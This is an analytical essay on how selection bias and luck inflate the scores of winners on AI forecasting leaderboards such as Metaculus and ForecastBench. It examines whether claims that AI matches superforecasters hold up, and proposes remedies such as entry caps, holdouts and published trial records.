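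If the fall reversal was real, luck in the choice of the 112 questions can't explain it, because the holdout had already tested for that. Scores on both the 112 questions and the holdout measured agreement with the community's forecasts, which is a different skill from predicting outcomes. Metaculus also suggests that some community forecasts were out of date, and that the search used one forecast per question while live bots combine several.

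Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes tuning on a much larger scale. Mantic trained a model using a pool of 45,000 questions that language models had generated from the news. A single outcome is a noisy training signal. In one of Mantic's simulations, an overconfident forecast outscored a calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast was better on average. Mantic therefore combined the score on the actual outcome with an expected score based on forecasts from several leading models. This resembles Wilson's method, but it also uses the real outcomes.

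Mantic then tested the model on 200 numerical questions from Metaculus, Polymarket, Kalshi and its own platform, all with forecast dates after the base model's knowledge cutoff of September 15, 2026. It was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort and cost a fifteenth as much. A test set later than the training data protects against more than a random holdout does, because the model can't learn the answers from related training questions about the same weeks.

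On a live leaderboard, nobody can tune a system on its test questions, because the answers don't exist yet. Developers can still apply what they learn in one round to the next. In a Metaculus survey, 54% of participants said the two-week MiniBench tournament was useful for this. Each new round gives the revised bot a fair test, but many variants can enter the same round, and the best one's score will be partly luck. The fixed-list formulas estimate that luck better than they estimate the luck in a lab's private search, because no team can revise a forecast after seeing its score on the same question.

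## Do winners keep their lead on new questions?

The most direct way to measure how much of a lead was luck is to choose the winner on one set of questions and score it on another. Any lead that remains is skill, apart from noise in the second score. Metaculus has run this test on its best bots in six seasons since 2024.

### A team chosen on other questions

Before its first bot tournament had finished, Metaculus decided to choose one team of bots and make a single comparison with the professionals, instead of comparing dozens of bots with them one by one.

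In spring 2026, it drew the professionals' questions at random from each week's upcoming bot questions, which left 198 scored questions that only bots answered. It ranked the bots on those 198 by total spot peer score, took the top ten and merged their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It merged the ten professionals' forecasts in the same way. The head-to-head score on a question is then:

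100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

Each probability is the one a team gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the bot team averaged −1.25 on the 99 shared questions, with a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37. A score of −1.25 on one question is equivalent to giving the outcome 70% instead of 70.9%. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

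Metaculus chose the ten bots based on their results on other questions, so selection did not inflate this score. The score is still noisy, since the interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. The true gap would have to be about 4.5 points for a test of this size to detect it four times in five.

In summer 2026 the bot team scored −0.26 (p = 0.935). Wilson's test of the change since spring gave p = 0.784, which is no evidence of improvement. The first p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2, so the summer score is less precise than the spring one, though closer to zero.

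| Season | Bot team against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (from the p-value) |

The jump between 2025 and 2026 is too large to be noise, and Metaculus used the same selection rule in both years. Some of the jump may come from the larger field, which grew from 96 bots in Q2 2025 to 173 in spring 2026. The ten best bots in a larger field tend to be better even if the typical bot hasn't improved.

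The summer results also show that the ten chosen bots had real skill. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, nearly 12 points worse than the chosen ten. If the bots had been equally good and their ranking on the bot-only questions had been luck, the median of 274 forecasts should have been at least as accurate as the median of ten.

Metaculus tried more than twenty team sizes on the spring data. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and a team of four scored best. Reporting the team of four as the headline result would have reintroduced selection bias, because Metaculus would have picked the team size on the same 99 questions it used to score the team.

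### Within one season

The team's score doesn't show how far each chosen bot fell back, because peer scores depend on who else answered, and the field on the shared questions included the professionals. The ranks can still be compared.

Of the ten bots that Metaculus chose based on their results on the 198 bot-only questions, six were also among the top ten bots on the 99 shared questions. If the ranking had been pure luck in a field of 173, the expected overlap would have been less than one. GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, the first two on Metaculus's list, were first and second among the bots on the shared questions, and manticAI, third on the list, came ninth.

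That is good persistence, though some of it probably comes from how many questions each bot answered. Ranking by total score rewards answering more questions, and a bot that misses questions in one set is likely to miss them in the other. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points on the shared questions, more than GreeneiBot2's 20.5, but ranked fifth among the bots because it answered only 71 of the 99. The two sets also came from the same weeks, so a bot whose approach happened to suit the news then would have done well on both.

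### From season to season

A new season is a harder test because the events are new, but the competitors also change. Three of the ten bots on the Q2 2025 team, pgodzinai, manticAI and CumulativeBot, were also on the spring 2026 team. The Q2 winner, Panshul42, was not on the later team, although it placed eighth among the bots on the shared questions. Three returning bots out of ten is several times what luck would produce, but well below the six out of ten within one season.

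A bot's fall in rank over a year is poor evidence that its early lead was luck, because an unchanged bot drops when better ones enter. Metaculus's own bots are the clearest example, since each keeps its model and roughly the same prompt. Its GPT-4o bot placed 4th of 55 in the first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Better models kept arriving, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the first result was lucky. Metaculus also warns that late entrants start with zero points in the middle of the table, which pushes weak bots down.

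The bot running OpenAI's o3 allows a cleaner comparison. In Q2 2025 it ranked second of 96 overall and first among the 42 bots that Metaculus ran itself. In spring 2026 it was outside the overall top twenty but still fourth among Metaculus's 65 bots, behind three that used newer models. Its skill relative to bots with the same prompt held up well, but outside bots overtook it, probably with better scaffolds. Metaculus's best bot each season placed 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd overall in the first four seasons, then 10th in fall 2025 and 18th in spring 2026.

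Similarly, Bastani and colleagues reported that the median forecast of a group from the general public fell from second in ForecastBench's early results to 22nd a year later because newer models had overtaken it.

When there is little real difference between variants, the winner changes from season to season. Over three seasons in 2025, Metaculus ran bots that were identical except for their news-search provider. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's summary of eleven of its own analyses, reports that no provider kept an advantage from one season to the next, so anyone who switched to each season's best provider would have been responding to noise. In spring 2026, Metaculus tried eleven search setups with the model DeepSeek-R1. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with 3.47 points, against 3.23 for AskNews, but the interval for Sonar Pro's score ran from −2.04 to 8.99.

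Traits of successful bots can be checked in the same way. Four traits looked significant in spring 2026 before correction. One was hours of development, which had a correlation of 0.32 with score, but *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the correlation for fall 2025 as 0.08. Another was looking up similar questions, which held up better. In fall, 34% of prize winners had done something close to it, compared with none of the other respondents (p = 0.04). A trait that appears in two seasons is more likely to be real than one with a smaller p-value in a single season.

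Some bot makers also do well in contests that Metaculus runs mainly for people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes, a member of the spring bot team, led the summer Metaculus Cup on August 20, 2026, with the bots cassi and manticAI in fourth and fifth. Preseen had come third in the spring Cup. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes these contests as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

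Cassi AI's system has the highest measured edge over the market on ForecastBench, and luck could account for much or all of that edge. But a bot called cassi also came sixth of 173 in Metaculus's spring tournament and was fourth in the Cup in August. If the bot is Cassi AI's, luck on one board's questions can't explain all three results. Together they would make it likely that Cassi is a strong forecaster, but they don't show that it beats the market price. The system may also differ between contests.

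### How stable ForecastBench's ranking is

ForecastBench's 50-day wait for new entries is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis of how quickly rankings settle. Rankings at 50 days had a rank correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 with later rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship), and close to 70% of the models in the top quarter were still there later.

The two figures are consistent. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.8 implies that about 68% of the top quarter will stay there, and 0.9 implies about 77%. With no correlation, 25% would stay by luck. So the ranking after 50 days separates strong models from weak ones well. The random-halves test of ForecastBench's market questions gave a similar result, with an average correlation of 0.87.

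First place is less secure. Suppose 100 entries are ranked twice, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sets of scores. On average, the winner of the first ranking will score about as well in the second as a typical runner-up, and will usually finish in the top eight. This would happen even if nobody improved their system in the meantime.

The correlation also depends on how much the entries differ in skill. If two scores come from separate, equally large sets of questions, their correlation is h², the share of the variance that comes from skill. A correlation of 0.85 across the whole board therefore means that 15% of the variance is luck. If the leading entries' true skills are spread a third as widely, with the same amount of noise, the variance from skill falls to a ninth and the correlation drops to about 0.39. On a board with as wide a range of skill as ForecastBench's, a high overall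 correlation is therefore easy to achieve and is weak evidence of the order of the top five.

The figures may also slightly overstate how well winners keep their lead. ForecastBench's scores accumulate, so a later ranking usually includes the questions behind the earlier one. If the institute compared cumulative rankings, the later scores still included some of the early luck, and the correlation with scores on new questions only would be lower.

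Resampling old results can give a similar impression of stability. *Learning to forecast* describes a 2022 contest in which 21 people forecast a German stock index, temperatures and wind speeds. Its organizers redrew the weeks of the contest 10,000 times. Two participants between them won more than 80% of the redraws, and ten never won. This shows that the result didn't depend on a few particular weeks, but not that the two leaders would win again in new weeks, because every redraw reuses the scores that made them leaders.

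Rankings carry over less well to a different kind of question. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models to predict the future of simulated worlds, including their cities, technologies and treasuries. Across 30 models, the ranking on these questions had a correlation of 0.43 with the ranking on ForecastBench's dataset questions, though with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The simulated scores had a similar correlation, 0.48, with an index of general AI capability, so the two forecasting tests may agree only because stronger models do better at most things.

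### Superforecasters, trading algorithms and Kaggle

Three older bodies of evidence show how differently winners can fare on new data.

The most encouraging evidence is about human forecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (Mellers et al., 2015) describes forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored. After each year, the researchers put roughly the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. If those forecasters had mostly been lucky, their accuracy should have dropped back towards the average the next year, but for two years in a row it did not.

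The field contained thousands of volunteers with a wide range of skill, and each forecaster answered many questions. Both facts make the top scorers more likely to be skilled. But after the superforecasters were chosen, they worked with other strong forecasters and had more reason to try hard, so the comparison isn't a pure test of selection. Mellers and colleagues concluded that superforecasters were partly discovered and partly created. The improvement from better teammates could have hidden a drop in scores from losing earlier good luck.

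Past performance was a far weaker predictor for trading algorithms. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) studied 888 strategies that users had developed on Quantopian, an online platform for testing trading rules, each with at least six months of market data from after its development. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.16.

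Noise in the later results is another reason for such a low figure. By the formula 1/√y, where y is the number of years, a Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a perfect measure of skill would have predicted the later results poorly. The same study found stronger evidence for overfitting. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest. Noise in the later results can't produce that pattern, since it affects heavily tested and lightly tested strategies alike.

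*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see their score on a public leaderboard each time, which could inflate the public scores through the same selection bias. Kaggle decides the final ranking with a separate set of data that it uses only once. Contestants' public scores were mostly a good guide to their final scores.

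One explanation is that competing models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) shows that image classifiers built for ImageNet, a well-known benchmark, agreed on individual images much more often than their accuracy alone would imply. The paper also proves that such agreement reduces overfitting, just as it lowers the effective number of trials. Large test sets also reduce overfitting. Test sets in machine learning often have thousands of examples, while a new ForecastBench entry may have fewer than a hundred resolved market questions.

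### Which of these a forecasting leaderboard resembles

A forecasting leaderboard as a whole looks most like Kaggle or the superforecaster tournaments. Its entries differ widely in skill, many share a language model or a market price, and nobody can tune a forecast on a question that hasn't resolved. The ten bots Metaculus chose did far better on new questions than the full field, and ForecastBench's ranking correlates at 0.8 or more with later rankings.

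The contest for first place on market questions is closer to trading, because in both the price already reflects most of what other people know, so true edges are small and hard to tell apart. If the true edges of the roughly 90 serious competitors have a spread of 0.005 to 0.010, and their scores are all as noisy as Cassi's, the earlier estimates give an h² between 0.24 and 0.56. We should expect the same correlation between their scores on two separate sets of questions, each the size of Cassi's. That is higher than the correlation for trading algorithms and well below the one for the whole board.

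This estimate leaves out one difference that favors forecasters. Traders who find a profitable pattern tend to remove it by trading on it, so a strategy's true performance can decline after its discovery. Forecasts don't change leaderboard questions this way. But market prices may become harder to beat if traders start using the same AI systems, which would shrink a forecaster's edge even if all of it had been skill.

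The private tuning that labs do on resolved questions looks more like the Quantopian case. FutureSearch says it has checked that its rankings from pastcasting track its rankings from live questions, but it relies on pastcasting to build its own forecaster, so it has a stake in the result. Even if the two rankings agree for quite different models, that would be weak evidence that they agree for near-identical variants.

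## Do the claims that AI matches superforecasters allow for selection?

On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Using one-sided tests, it found no significant gap on the tournament board between the superforecasters and four AI submissions: one from Cassi AI (p = 0.41), two from xAI (0.16 and 0.15) and one from Google DeepMind (0.14). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute said no model had done before. On the preliminary board, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters, up from one shortly before.

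The institute warned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also warned that rankings could change as more questions resolve. It did not discuss the number of entries or the nightly updates.

Earlier parity claims came mostly from pastcasting, which means forecasting questions that have already resolved. Alur and colleagues' system, for example, scored 0.108 on ForecastBench questions against 0.111 for the superforecasters, a gap of about one standard error. Metaculus concluded in *AI forecasting in 2026* that none of these claims had ruled out leaked answers or noise. The July claim rests on live questions, so leaks are much less of a concern.

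### Failing to find a gap

The superforecasters are in the top row of a table that the institute posted the same day and de Neufville reproduces, so the p-values describe how far the AI systems trailed them. A p-value of 0.41 corresponds to trailing by about 0.2 standard errors, and the other three to trailing by about one standard error.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a real difference can produce a high p-value when there is too little data to detect it. ForecastBench has this problem. The superforecasters' overall score has a standard error of about 0.0045. Cassi's is probably similar, so the gap between them has a standard error of roughly 0.0065. The test would then miss a true gap of 0.015 one time in four and a gap half that size about two times in three. The institute estimates that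 0.015 is about a year of AI progress.

If ten systems all truly trailed the superforecasters by a year of progress, two or three would probably still test as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Systems that have answered few questions pass this test most easily, because their scores are the noisiest.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two forecasters are about equally good. In the procedure Lakens (2017) describes in *Equivalence Tests*, they first choose the smallest difference in score that would matter, such as 0.005. They then run one test to rule out that the AI is worse by more than 0.005 and another to rule out that it is better by more than 0.005. Both tests succeed only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.005 and 0.005.

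With a standard error of 0.0065, that interval extends about 0.011 on each side of the measured gap, so even a system with a measured gap of zero could not pass. For a truly equal system to have an 80% chance of passing, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.0017, which would take about 14 times as many resolved questions on both sides.

### One human score against the best of many

The superforecasters are a baseline chosen in advance, while Cassi's system is the top AI entry on a board of 273. On market questions, Cassi's measured edge exceeds the superforecasters' by 0.0047. By most of the earlier estimates, luck accounts for at least 0.010 of Cassi's edge, enough to reverse that order.

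Selection also affects the p-value of 0.41. If luck added 0.010 to Cassi's market score, it added half that, 0.005, to the overall score. Without that luck, Cassi would trail by about one standard error and its p-value would be about 0.16, close to those of xAI and DeepMind.

Cassi also had more than one chance to score well. In January, the Forecasting Research Institute described two entries from Cassi, one of which used a language model to review forecasts that were far from the market price. That entry did better by nearly 0.01, though much of the difference may be real skill.

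### The first night that any entry crosses the line

According to Dominus, an AI system first passed the superforecasters on market questions on June 29, 2026. The leaderboard updates nightly, so an entry that narrowly trails has many chances to move ahead for a while.

Suppose the superforecasters' published score is a fixed line and an AI system is truly worse than that. If its questions resolve steadily and independently, the chance that it is above the line on at least one night approaches twice the chance on the first night, however long the board runs. The increase is limited because the system's average settles towards its true skill. Having many entries raises the chance much more:

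| True gap, in standard errors on the first night | One system, first night | One system, any night | At least one of 20, first night | At least one of 20, any night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 32% | 97% | over 99% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 37% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.27% | 3% | 5% |

Cassi still led on August 11, six weeks later, so its lead lasted longer than some earlier crossings. But the August score includes the June questions, so this only weakly confirms the lead.

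Checking results repeatedly is more misleading when someone runs a significance test each time and stops at the first significant result. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of finding a "significant" difference between two equally good treatments at the 5% level as 5% with one test, 14% with five, 25% with 20, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. With unlimited tests, a false finding is certain. These figures assume that each test adds the same amount of data, so a nightly update that adds only a few questions raises the chance of a false finding by less.

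*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method that remains valid however often someone checks the results. It recalculates an interval after each question, producing a confidence sequence. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true average difference between the two forecasters up to that point.

Such methods work like a series of bets, in which a gambler starts with $1 and wagers, question by question, that one forecaster will outscore the other. If that forecaster is no better on average, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. An analyst can therefore check the results every night and declare a winner as soon as the gambler's total reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false finding.

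This protection widens the intervals. A common version for normally distributed scores extends at least three standard errors on each side instead of two. Cassi's edge over the market is about 2.5 standard errors, so such an interval would include zero even before correcting for the number of entries.

### Luck in the human score

The human results come from 39 superforecasters who forecast only once. Their true market edge could easily be one standard error from the measured one in either direction, which would put it at 0.009, well below Cassi's measured 0.022, or at 0.026, above it.

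Even if an AI system answered an unlimited number of market questions, its gap to the superforecasters would still have a standard error of 0.0086. The same error affects every AI system's comparison with them. If the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, many systems would seem to catch up with them at about the same time, and if they were lucky, every system would look weaker than it is.

Extrapolating from 2024 adds more error. On dataset questions, older models link the superforecasters to other models, because they answered some of the same questions as each group. On market questions, the market price provides the link, but it may have become more accurate since 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes 2026 as the year prediction markets became a multi-billion-dollar industry. If prices became more accurate as markets grew, they were easier to beat in 2024,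 which would favor the superforecasters.

Good Judgment argues that the 2024 round understated what superforecasters can do because they had to answer many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams. On average, about eight of them answered each question. The company's smallest commercial projects use at least 16, who can also update their forecasts. AI developers have since learned what kinds of dataset questions to expect.

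### Would some system pass by chance anyway?

The objection that some system will eventually beat the superforecasters by luck is older than the July claim. In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat their benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent as writing, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

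Good Judgment sells human forecasts and benefits from doubts about AI, but the institute also noted in its full report that multiple attempts give AI systems an advantage. The objection holds for systems close to the superforecasters. If 20 systems were each two standard errors behind, at least one would more likely than not appear to match the superforecasters at some point. Systems much further behind would almost never do so by luck.

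The company also selects which human successes to publicize. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives its forecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat wins Alaska's undecided race. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%. If the Democrat had lost there, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

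The main reply to the objection is that several teams reached the superforecasters' level at about the same time, using different methods. In January, xAI said it gave its own model search tools and averaged eight forecasts, while Cassi said its pipeline combined two OpenAI models. One lucky entry can't explain why 17 submissions scored above the superforecasters, but a human score that understated the superforecasters' skill could. The human dataset score is less noisy than the market score, though, because it rests on 521 questions. The 17 submissions also don't all come from separate teams, since three are Torchcast's.

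Contests with other human opponents are better evidence because they don't depend on the 2024 round. In summer 2026, Metaculus's professionals led its bot team by a negligible 0.26 points, although Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot. On August 20, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so any one placing involves a lot of luck, but two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer.

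Good Judgment cites a less favorable Financial Times test, in which an AI system only matched the market on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered about 14 decisions, too few to distinguish a small edge from none.

Together, these contests make it likely that the best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters. They support rough parity more strongly than the July p-values do, but they don't show which side is ahead.

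### Trading profits

AI forecasting startups also point to their profits. At a 2026 prediction market conference, one founder told Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said their company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander acknowledged that the stock result could be luck but believed both founders, partly because the second company reported similar margins on Kalshi and Polymarket. Astral Codex Ten identifies the companies as Preseen and FutureSearch.

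People tend to hear only from the winners. A founder whose AI lost money has little reason to mention it at a conference, so nobody knows how many others tried. This selection could easily explain the stock market claim. If 50 startups with no skill each held a portfolio with a typical yearly swing of 12 percentage points relative to the market, the best one would, on average, finish the year about 27 points ahead of the market.

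The Kalshi claim is much harder to attribute to luck. If every bet had been at a fair price, the account's expected value would have stayed at $35, so its chance of ever reaching $2 million would have been at most one in 57,000. Even if 1,000 people had tried, the chance that any of them succeeded would have been below 2%. These figures assume that the story is accurate and nobody added more money. If the founder had deposited $1,000 in total, the limit would be one in 2,000.

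But a real profit on Kalshi doesn't show that the AI forecasts as well as superforecasters. A trader can choose the few markets that are badly priced, while a ForecastBench entrant is scored on every question in the round. An AI can also search hundreds of markets a week, which few people have time to do. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and competitors were using similar systems.

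### The new superforecaster round

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but it had published no results by early December.

A new round in which superforecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions would remove the extrapolation and allow paired comparisons. But if as many questions resolve as in the 2024 round and the usual spread of 0.065 holds, the overall gap will still have a standard error of about 0.0045. Even a measured gap of zero would then show equality only to within about 0.007, or half a year of AI progress. The market questions could also take years to resolve, since only 57 of the 90 from July 2024 had resolved by August 2026.

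## What can a leaderboard do to limit selection bias?

Readers can correct a winner's score for selection bias only if they know how many entries it beat and how similar those entries were. Leaderboard operators can publish that information, or they can set rules that reduce the bias.

### Caps on entries

The simplest rule is to limit how many systems a team may enter. Suppose ten equally good teams compete, and one enters ten independent variants while the others enter one each. That team has 10 of the 19 entries, so its chance of winning is about 53%. A cap of three entries per team would lower that to 25%, and a cap of one would lower it to 10%.

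A cap on entries per team does less to reduce the inflation of the winner's score, which depends on the whole field. If 30 teams each enter three equally good, independent variants, a limit of one per team cuts the field from 90 to 30 but lowers the multiplier only from 2.47 to 2.04. The main benefit is that a team with one slot has to choose its variant beforehand, using old questions, so the luck in that choice doesn't carry over to the live score.

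Metaculus allowed one bot per person or team in its first bot tournament in 2024, which was stricter than the limit of one prize-eligible bot per user in its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* proposed that Chatbot Arena set and publish a limit on private variants, such as three per company at a time. The European weather center ECMWF limits each team to three models in its contest for AI weather models, according to its *Submitting Forecasts*. But ECMWF ranks each team by its best model, which inflates a team's score by about 0.85 standard errors if its three models are independent and equally good.

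Teams can evade a cap by opening several accounts. Metaculus's 2024 instructions explained how to register a second account with the same email address. Its general contest rules disqualify anyone who enters more than once, but someone has to notice the duplicate entry. In *About the submission limits* (2022), the organizer of a contest on the site Grand Challenge wrote that the site had no automatic check for teammates submitting separately, so staff had to find them by hand. ForecastBench gives each team access by email, which makes it harder to set up a duplicate team.

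Caps on entries also restrict research. Metaculus entered eleven search setups and found that they performed about equally well. A team could still enter several setups if it named in advance the one to be ranked, and the board displayed the others without a rank.

### A record of every trial

A cap achieves little if teams can withdraw their failures. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Chatbot Arena had silently retired 205 of 243 public models, while its official list of retired models named only 47. The paper recommended permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and listing every model that the operators remove. These measures would preserve the losers' results, which analysts need to estimate the effective number of trials, but they wouldn't lower the winner's score.

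ForecastBench already comes close to keeping a permanent public record of every entry. Bastani and colleagues promise to publish each set of forecasts a day after submission, and the leaderboard file has a public revision history, from which Dominus collected 239 versions. Teams may dislike a permanent record of their failures, but anonymity removes most of that drawback. Each anonymous team would need to keep a single label so that readers could still count its entries.

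Trials that never reach the leaderboard are harder to record. LMArena could count Meta's private variants because it hosted them, but a forecasting lab tests prompts on its own computers. An operator could ask each lab for a complete list of its variants, fixed before the lab sees any scores. Yang and Chen found no complete logs of this kind for the public leaderboards they examined.

Asking labs how many variants they tried penalizes those that answer honestly, because the correction grows with the number declared. Suppose two labs each measure an edge of 0.010 on 400 questions after trying 50 independent variants. To reach a deflated score of 0.95, a lab that reports all 50 needs an edge of 0.0128 and fails, while a lab that reports only one needs 0.0053 and passes.

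An operator can at least discourage labs from withholding their number of trials by assuming a large number when a lab declares none. If the default is 500, the lab that declares nothing gets a deflated score of 0.51, and the lab that reports honestly gets 0.79. A lab that understates its trials still scores highest. Metaculus requires bot makers to let its staff inspect their code, and the same requirement could cover test logs, although a lab could delete those. Scoring the chosen variant on new questions is safer, because the number of earlier trials then doesn't matter.

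### Choosing on one set of questions and scoring on the next

Metaculus uses a holdout to score its team of ten bots. A leaderboard could do something similar for all its entries, with a qualifying round that picks finalists and a later round that ranks them, but this would reduce selection bias only modestly. If 90 independent entries are equally good, ranking them on all the questions inflates the winner's score by 2.47 standard errors. With ten finalists, the inflation is only 1.54 standard errors, but if the final uses half the questions, the standard error is 41% larger, so the inflation equals 2.18 of the original standard errors. It disappears only if the first half of the questions selects a single winner and the second half is used only to score it.

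Holding questions back also lowers the chance of detecting a real edge. Suppose there are 400 questions and 50 independent entries, one with a true edge of 0.010 and the rest matching the market. Testing all 50 on every question, with a correction for 50 tests, detects the good entry about half the time. Choosing the leader on 200 questions and testing it on the other 200 detects the good entry only about a third of the time, mostly because another entry often leads on the first 200 by luck. When all the candidates are public, it is therefore better to test them on every question and correct for their number. A holdout is worth the lower chance of detection when nobody knows how many candidates there were.

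A second stage would also delay the results. Metaculus expected some questions from its spring 2026 tournament to resolve as late as May 31, and planned to pay prizes in June or July. On ForecastBench, a second stage would add at least another 50 days to the wait, and market questions can take years to resolve.

A continuously updated leaderboard could avoid most of this bias by adding a column that shows each entry's score on only the questions that resolved after somebody singled the entry out. Cassi's score would start on July 16, 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out. The column would cover few questions at first and become more informative as more resolved.

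### Frozen entries

Scores from different rounds measure a single forecaster only if that forecaster doesn't change between rounds. Outside developers on Metaculus may change their bots during a season, so a bot's final score may average several versions. The 2024 rules let developers change their bots and test them on closed questions, but not preview a bot's forecasts on open questions and then adjust it.

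If a team freezes its system and enters every round, its score becomes less noisy without any new selection. At the rate of ForecastBench's 2026 rounds, reaching 400 resolved market questions would take two to five months of forecasting. By then the underlying language model may have been retired by its supplier, or the team may be selling a better system. A leaderboard could allow updates but score each new version in a separate row. Each new row would have to count towards the team's cap, or teams could use updates to get extra entries.

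### Publishing forecasts and printing ties

Publishing every forecast lets outsiders measure selection bias, though it doesn't limit it. Dominus could test ForecastBench's entries against the market only because the files are public. If the files appear after the deadline, rivals can't copy the forecasts on the same questions, but they can still study them. A company that sells forecasts also gives away a sample of its product.

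ForecastBench's files would be more useful if they shared an identifier for each entry with the leaderboard, since most rows can't be matched by name. It would also help if outside teams stated whether their system saw the market price.

Operators can also print tiers or corrected scores beside the raw ranking, as *SOTA or Luck?* recommends. To plan a benchmark with its method, operators choose the largest acceptable inflation and work out how many questions that requires. For ten equally good, independent forecasters with a per-question spread of 0.065, keeping the inflation below 0.005 takes about 400 questions, below 0.002 about 2,500, and below 0.001 about 10,000.

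Some gaps near the top will never be resolved. If the best two systems differ by 0.003 in true skill, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 2,900 independent questions. At the 2026 pace, that is one to three years of rounds, and few systems stay in use that long. The leaderboard should report such systems as tied.

An entry with few resolved questions can reach the top tier just because its skill is uncertain and its interval is therefore wide. Requiring a minimum number of questions for the top tier would prevent this. Dominus proposes an even easier addition, a line on the leaderboard marking the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price.

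### When only the winner gets a prize

As the simulated tournaments showed, a contest with one prize can reward exaggeration even when its scoring rule rewards honesty. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who think an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both answer honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by their own estimate they have a 20% chance of winning. If they answered 95% instead, they would win whenever the event happens, which raises that chance to 80%.

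Real contestants do this kind of calculation. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle contest to forecast college basketball games, modeled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

Exaggeration also increases selection inflation. In the earlier example, with a market price of 60% and a true probability of 70%, an honest forecast has an edge of 0.010. A forecast of 80% has no edge, and its measured edge has twice the spread. If 50 forecasters each answer their own 400 questions of this kind, the winner will show an edge of about 0.020 whether all of them are honest or all of them exaggerate. Half of that edge is real if they are honest, and none of it is if they exaggerate.

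Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that, contrary to a common assumption, honest forecasts are not always the best way to win, even in a contest with many questions. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the rest always answer 50%. If every true probability is 10% or 90%, the expert does better by answering 30% or 70%. With honest forecasts, the expert beats the others if more than 70% of the events go the likelier way. With the cautious forecasts, the expert needs only more than 60%. Over 20 questions, this cuts the expert's chance of failing to win outright from about 1% to 0.04%. The gain is tiny, but the published forecasts are 20 points away from what the expert believes.

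Monroe and colleagues also proved that two forecasters will be nearly honest if they are well matched and uncertain about each other's forecasts. In a larger field, each contestant has to beat the best of the others, so Monroe and colleagues expect even good forecasters to exaggerate. They suggest showing less on the live leaderboard, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind.

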